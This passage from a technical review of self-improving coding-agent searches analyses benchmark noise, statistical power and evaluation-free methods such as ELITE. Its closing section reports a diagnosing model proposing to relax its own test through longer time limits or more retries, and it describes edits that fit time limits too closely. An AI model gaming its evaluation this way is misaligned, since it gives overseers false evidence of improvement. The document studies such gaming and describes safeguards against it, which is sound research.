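Even a weak prediction is useful for choosing one of eight edits. This is clearest at the first step of the search, where all eight proposals have the same parent and differ only in their text. The agent produced by the formula's chosen edit solved 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points more of the held-out tasks than the agent produced by the first proposal on the list. Each figure is an average over 12 searches.

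The next table shows how the final agents did on held-out tasks, again averaged over 12 searches. "Parent's score only" is a version of the formula without the eight numbers from the edit.

| Method | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | Polyglot, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Best trial edit | 85.1% | 60.6% | 82.8% | 24.2% |
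| Parent's score only | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Full formula | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

The full formula has the highest average in every column, but its lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents is small. On HumanEval+, the lead is 1.9 points with GPT-4o, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and 0.1 points with Claude. The largest lead, 2.7 points on Polyglot with GPT-4o, is about 1.9 standard errors, estimated from the spread of the 12 searches, so it could also be due to chance. There is better evidence that using the edit's text along with the parent's score helps. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the gain was 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.65 to 5.0.

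The trial edits used most of the formula's task runs, 72% on HumanEval+ and 66% on Polyglot. Testing the 24 parents of some of those edits took another 14% and 17%. With the remaining runs, the formula tested only a sixth or a seventh as many children as Huxley-Gödel selection and did at least as well.

If the same weights worked for a second search, that search would need only about 1,200 task runs on HumanEval+ instead of 8,496. Darzi and colleagues did not try this, and fitted new weights with a new random projection for every search. Counting only task runs makes the formula look better than it should, because it needs 192 proposals for the 24 steps and 96 trial edits, while Huxley-Gödel selection needs 144 or 176. The difference matters if a strong, expensive model writes the edits.

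The formula does not measure whether an edit works. Changing a setting from off to on might decide whether a new feature runs, but it hardly changes the text, so the eight numbers would be almost the same. The formula also uses no information about the parent's code except the parent's score, so an edit that adds a test-running tool would be rated the same whether or not the parent already had one. As a search continues, the agents differ more and more from those that supplied the trial edits, so the fixed weights probably become less reliable.

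### A search that runs no benchmark tasks

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* describes ELITE, a search that never tests its candidates on benchmark tasks. It doesn't try to predict which candidate is best. Instead, it takes useful parts from several candidates and combines them in one new agent. Each generation goes as follows:

1. A language model reads the current agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, and describes seven different weaknesses with a remedy for each.
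2. The agent carries out the seven remedies separately, so that there are seven children of the same parent.
3. Automatic checks remove children that don't compile, can't load their tools, or change files outside the permitted area.
4. The agent reads summaries of the remaining children, studies the complete edits of one to three of them, and writes a new version of the parent that combines their compatible parts.
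5. The new version becomes the next parent if it passes stricter checks, which include short simulated runs of its main program. Otherwise the search keeps the old parent.

In one generation, the parent's command-line tool didn't report whether a command had failed, and it froze when a command printed 100,000 lines. One child fixed only the first fault, and another fixed only the second. An agent that combined both fixes returned all 100,000 lines and the correct failure code.

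The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both editing and task runs. The two older searches guided their choices with 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks in existing codebases. The researchers then scored all the final agents on those 60 tasks and on 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks that no search had used. The scores are averages of three searches.

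| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task runs in the search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the other two searches on the SWE-bench Pro tasks used to guide them, and it beat them on the other benchmarks. ELITE never selects an agent by its score, so its scores contain no winner's curse. The other two searches' SWE-bench Pro scores probably do, since those searches picked their winners on the same tasks. But ELITE also gained 25.6 points on SWE-bench Pro and only 9.3 and 5.3 on the other benchmarks, so much of the difference between benchmarks is not due to overfitting. The starting agent evidently had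 faults that hurt it most on SWE-bench Pro.

With Qwen-3.7-Plus, however, ELITE scored 45.6% on the guiding tasks, below the Darwin Gödel Machine (50.0%) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (48.3%). It was again ahead on the two benchmarks not used to guide the search. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines had only one run each with this model.

The three repeats of each search agree surprisingly well, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.3 points for ELITE. Zeng and colleagues measured 3.5 to 4.0 points between repeated tests of one agent on a similar number of Terminal-Bench tasks, and agents from separate searches should differ more than that. The runs in this experiment may have been less random, or three repeats may be too few to show the full spread.

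Skipping the tests also saved less money than one might expect. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's 800 task runs and all its edits cost $30 in total, so a task run cost less than four cents on average. The time saved depends on how many jobs each search ran at once. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote one candidate at a time, and ELITE wrote seven.

### What ELITE cannot see

In one DeepSeek search, the researchers tested the first generation's seven children after the search finished. Six solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and one solved 3.3%. The combined agent solved 81.7%, more than five of the seven but less than the best. Almost any sensible edit to this starting agent would have gained about 20 points, so this was an easy test for a search without scores. The next four successful generations added only five points in total, and two of them made the agent worse. ELITE kept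 the changes from those two because it checks only that an agent runs.

Those checks were also imprecise. They rejected seven of the 48 children in that search, six of them wrongly. But removing the checks was much worse, as the next table shows. It compares ELITE with versions that choose the next agent differently. The first and last rows are averages of three searches, and the others are single searches.

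| How the search gets the next agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines parts of several children | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| A model picks one child from its code | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| SIFT-style comparisons pick one child | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
| A test on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks picks one child | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Combines parts, without validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

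Without the few-second checks that code compiles and loads, the final agents were worse than the starting agent on all three benchmarks. These checks therefore mattered more than the choice between reading code and running tasks. Luo and colleagues' poor results from searching without scores also suggest this, since some of their searches ended with a scaffold that barely worked.

The version with SIFT-style comparisons did well on two benchmarks but ended 18 points below the starting agent on the third, Polyglot. This result comes from a single search, and SIFT itself also uses task scores, which would probably have revealed such a loss if its tests had included Polyglot tasks. The version that tested every child used 210 task runs per generation and scored highest on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark its tests came from.

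ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold that was not its starting point in the main experiments, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. In one search of ten generations, the score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot. The last two gains amount to four and three more solved tasks.

A team could add a few tests to ELITE and still keep most of its savings. In the DeepSeek search described above, five generations each produced a new parent. Testing those five agents on 60 tasks each would take 300 runs and cost at most $12, at up to four cents per run. This would reveal large regressions, and the team could then return to an earlier agent. Changes of one or two tasks would still be within the noise.

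## The bias toward gains that small tests can detect

Most edits change a score by only a few tasks, so a short test often fails to show whether they helped. Noise of this kind can favour any candidate. A short test can also introduce a bias, which consistently favours some kinds of useful edit over others. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A test on $n$ tasks can reliably tell two candidates apart only if the difference between them is above a certain size, which shrinks as $n$ grows.
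2. Useful edits differ in how much they help, in how many tasks they affect, and in how long a task must run before they matter.
3. A short test contains few rare tasks, and sometimes few long ones, so an edit may gain less on it than on the full benchmark.
4. Gates and parent selection follow the score on the short test.

If all four hold, the search will favour edits whose gains are large, frequent and early, and will undervalue other edits that raise the full benchmark score just as much.

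### How large a gain has to be

Suppose a parent solves a share $p_1$ of tasks, its child solves $p_2$, and each runs its own random tasks. The number of tasks each agent needs is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Tests are usually designed to report a difference 5% of the time when there is none (the significance level) and to detect a real difference of a chosen size 80% of the time (the power). By these standards, telling a 20% success rate from a 40% one takes about 80 tasks per agent. Telling 40% from 45% takes about 1,500, three times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

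Sharing tasks reduces these numbers. If parent and child get different results on a share $d$ of the tasks, and the gain is $\Delta$, each needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and found that, out of 58 tasks, a typical edit repaired about seven and broke about six. That makes $d$ about 22%, so detecting a five-point gain takes about 700 shared tasks. The table shows the smallest gain that meets both standards for a parent that solves 40% of tasks.

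| Tasks per agent | Separate tasks | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 points | 16 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 6 points |

A search ranks candidates by their scores instead of applying these standards, so a small gain still improves a candidate's chances slightly.

### Three invented edits

Suppose a parent passes some tasks 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, for an average of 40%. Three children each add one edit:

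- **Editor fix.** The parent's file editor sometimes damages files. Fixing it raises the pass rate from 10% to 90% on a quarter of all tasks.
- **Memory.** The agent keeps notes that help only when a task runs for a long time. This raises the pass rate from 10% to 90% on one task in 16.
- **Small general gain.** A clearer prompt adds five points to the pass rate on every task.

The editor fix raises the full benchmark score by 20 points, and the other two fixes raise it by five points each. The next table shows how often each child would outscore its parent on the same 60 tasks if none of the 60 happened to be long.

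| Edit | Gain on full benchmark | Gain on the 60 tasks | Wins with one run per task | Wins with 16 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor fix | 20 points | 20 points | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Memory | 5 points | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| Small general gain | 5 points | 5 points | 81% | over 99.9% |

Repeating the tasks reduces the noise enough to reveal the small general gain. Revealing the memory edit's benefit would take different tasks, because the edit can't help on any task in this test. The edit might even score below its parent, since its notes take up prompt space on short tasks too.

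If one task in 16 is long, about 2% of random 60-task samples contain no long tasks, compared with about half of random ten-task samples. The risk of missing long tasks is greater when the sample is not random, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's 60-task test, which covers only two projects.

Testing every candidate on one fixed set of tasks makes scores easier to compare, but any type of task missing from the set is missing for every candidate in the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws tasks at random from a larger pool, so its scores are noisier but its tests can still include rare tasks.

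Time limits can hide gains as well. In their Terminal-Bench searches, Fu and colleagues stopped each run after 30 minutes, or at the task's own limit if that was shorter. An edit that helped only after half an hour could not raise an agent's score. The limit may be part of why the top scorers from those searches did poorly when retested, although luck is enough to explain it. The limit does not seem to have held back the starting agent, which scored about the same during the search and on the full benchmark.

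### The size of real edits

For the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, He compared each agent with its parent on the tasks both had run. The 39 edits gained 1.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. To estimate the noise, He used the version of the search without an archive, where scores barely moved and the changes had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If the main run was equally noisy, the true effects of its edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points.

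The noise was probably higher in the main run, because the agents without an archive solved about a fifth of the tasks, and the scores of an agent that fails most tasks every time vary less than those of one that solves half. If all 13 changed results in a typical comparison were due to chance, the noise would be 6.2 points and the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 3.6.

Even the higher estimate implies few large gains. If true effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points, about two of the 39 edits gained more than ten points, and about 11 gained between zero and five. A 60-task test would detect gains above ten points fairly well but would often miss those below five.

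He also simulated searches in which edits had no effect on average, using the spread, noise and selection rules of the real runs. The median best score in the simulated searches was 51%, compared with 50% in the real search. Selecting lucky and large gains is therefore enough to produce the observed rise. Because the simulation took its settings from the same runs, it shows that this explanation is possible but does not rule out others.

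The logs also contain edits that resemble the memory example. The search sometimes gave the editing agent a goal written by the search's designers instead of a failed task. One goal was to handle runs that exceed the model's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once. Six of the 34 attempts at this goal produced a working agent that ran at least 50 tasks, and all six hit the limit on a smaller share of tasks than their parents did. Another goal was to reduce empty patches, where the agent submits no change, and all eight working agents that ran at least 50 tasks did so.

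Edits with one of the designers' goals gained 0.34 points on average, about the same as the 0.33 gained by edits based on a failed task. Perhaps fixing these problems rarely solves a task, or perhaps 60 tasks are too few to show the benefit. The evidence that the goals worked is also limited, because it covers only agents that survived the early tests. When He counted every attempt, the goals' advantage was small and could have been due to chance.

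A search could still use this kind of measurement, since its logs already record how often an agent reaches the context limit or submits nothing. An edit aimed at one of these problems should change how often it occurs far more than it changes the pass rate. If the problem became less frequent, that would justify a longer test on suitable tasks, but it would not count as a gain in ability.

### Searches guided by a narrow test

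Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used only the Python tasks in Polyglot. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python, and worse on the other languages, than the agent from the search that used all six languages. We would expect this from the argument, since an edit that helps only with Rust or C++ cannot raise an agent's score on Python tests.

The result is weak evidence, however, because Polyglot has only 34 Python tasks. Each is worth almost three points, so a slight lead could be one or two tasks. Zhang and colleagues also say that, on the other languages, the Python agent performed comparably to the all-language agent overall and far better than the starting agent. Most of what the Python search found was evidently useful in the other languages too.

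The Python search could have specialised because it scored agents only on Python or because it proposed edits only in response to Python failures. He's analysis suggests the second mattered less. On Polyglot, edits made in response to a failure in one language repaired that language's other failures at a rate 6.0 points higher than the rest, but randomly pairing edits with failures would give a gap of 5.4 points. The comparison had only 41 edits, so it could have missed a modest effect.

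The model that runs the tasks also affects which gains a search can detect. The best agent from the Polyglot search gained 16.5 points on the full benchmark with o3-mini, the model used in the search. The same code raised the score only from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the improvements transfer to other models, but each of these gains is about three tasks. The search probably fixed problems that o3-mini had and Claude did not. The SWE-bench agent, however, transferred well, raising o3-mini's score from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0% to 59.5%.

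The comparison in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* is more worrying. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines improved greatly on the tasks that guided them but hardly at all on the two other benchmarks. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, they gained 17 and 15 points on the guiding tasks and six points each on SWE-bench Verified. On Polyglot, one gained nothing and the other gained eight points.

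The searches may have overfitted the guiding tasks, which would explain these results. Or they may have kept edits that are useful in general but rarely needed on the other benchmarks, and passed over edits that would have helped there. ELITE, which used no task scores, improved on the other benchmarks with DeepSeek, so the same model and starting agent could produce useful edits. But ELITE also combined changes from several children in each generation, so ignoring task scores may not be why it did better.

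### The experiment that would settle it

To test this argument directly, researchers could take a finished search, run every candidate several times on both the short test and the full benchmark, and group the edits by the kind of task they were meant to help. If the argument is right, the short test should rank edits for rare or long tasks lower than the full benchmark does, and repeating the short test should not remove this difference. None of the studies of agent search discussed above did this. In their replays, Luo and colleagues compared short and full tests of the same scaffolds, but they did not separate the scaffolds by kind of edit.

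The experiment would be affordable on Polyglot. Testing 41 candidates three times on all 225 tasks would take 27,675 runs, or about $2,300 at the price Zhang and colleagues paid for o3-mini. Polyglot would work well for studying edits that help with only one language, but poorly for studying memory features, because most of its tasks involve a single file.

Hyperparameter search is partly comparable, since a network with a low learning rate can look poor after a short training run and overtake the others later. In the Hyperband experiments, the shortest first test seems to have dropped some good settings too soon on handwritten digits, but not on the two harder datasets. Whether longer tests change the rankings therefore depends on the problem, and we can't infer from neural networks how often this happens with edits to an agent.

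### Objections

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive greatly reduces the harm by keeping weak scorers available as parents. In the invented example, the memory edit would score 40% on the short test and 45% on a test that showed its full value. Under the parent rule, the search would choose it as a parent 29% less often than if it had scored 45%, and its descendants could still turn out well. But the archive does not help the edit reach the 200-task test, which requires more than 40% and a place in the top two. It also does little for final selection, where the edit matters only if the winner descends from the agent that has it. Searches that drop weak candidates lose the edit immediately.

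Another reply is that small gains can add up even if the search never detects them individually. A child inherits its parent's edits, so a lineage with ten one-point gains would be ten points ahead. But small losses add up in the same way. Suppose half of all edits add two points and half remove two, and a search keeps a child if it beats its parent on 60 shared tasks, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The edits it keeps would add about 0.6 points on average, compared with two points under a perfect test. If the edits added or removed ten points instead, those it kept would add 9.3 on average.

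The evidence on whether small gains accumulate is mixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run without an archive, each working child replaced its parent regardless of its score, and the score rose from 20.0% to at most 23.3%. Simulations by He suggest that an average gain above about half a point per edit would probably have produced a higher score. ELITE used a stronger model and did better. In its search with Claude Opus 5.5, the score on SWE-bench Pro had risen by less than two points after one accepted change, about eight after three and almost 12 after six, or about two points per change. This single search suggests that small gains can accumulate when the model rarely makes harmful edits.

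Large gains are also arguably the right ones to find first. A search with a limited budget should fix a broken file editor before it refines a prompt. The bias does the most harm later, once the large gains are gone and the remaining edits are small. A search could run more tasks per candidate as it goes on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine does this to some extent, since it creates new agents less and less often, which leaves more runs for each. But the argument for finding large gains first does not justify missing the memory edit, which is worth as much as the small general gain and still goes unnoticed. Nor does it justify missing edits that make an agent cheaper to run, which a search can overlook because a pass rate does not measure cost. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, higher-scoring scaffolds tended to use more tokens.

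A last possibility is to choose a short test that predicts the full score well. She and Lin's work on fixed question sets shows that this can succeed, but a test fitted too closely to known agents may predict new agents' scores poorly. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes how a coding agent searched for ways to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and could see only each method's error in predicting one of them after fitting to the other five. Over 34 methods, that error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the coding agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

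The test covered one held-out model and involved predicting scores, which differs from ranking scaffolds. Still, a self-improving search faces a similar problem, because results from earlier agents show which tasks separated those agents, but a new kind of edit may matter on tasks that none of them could solve.

### Edits that loosen the test

A search can also favour edits that raise the score without improving the agent. In Polyglot searches with SIFT, Fu and colleagues found that the model that diagnosed failures occasionally proposed relaxing the test, for example by extending time limits or allowing more retries. They limited which files an edit could change and rejected any edit to the testing code. No proposal to relax the test made it into the final experiments.

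A candidate that edits the testing code can produce a false gain that a short test easily detects. If agents often run out of time, for example, a longer time limit immediately raises scores on many tasks by a clear margin. More task runs, or the full benchmark, would only make the false gain look more certain if they used the altered settings. The search needs to score every candidate with a copy of the testing code that no candidate can edit.

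There can be little difference between improving an agent and loosening its test. The Darwin Gödel Machine made an edit that let an agent start over after an empty patch, giving it more attempts. The edit still counts as an improvement because it changes only the agent's own code and uses no results from the hidden tests, whereas changing the number of attempts the benchmark allows would not count.

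An edit can fit a test's limits too closely even when the testing code is protected. For example, an edit that made an agent submit whatever it had after 25 minutes could raise the agent's score under SIFT's 30-minute limit on Terminal-Bench. This edit would break no rule, but the agent would do worse on tasks that allow more time.
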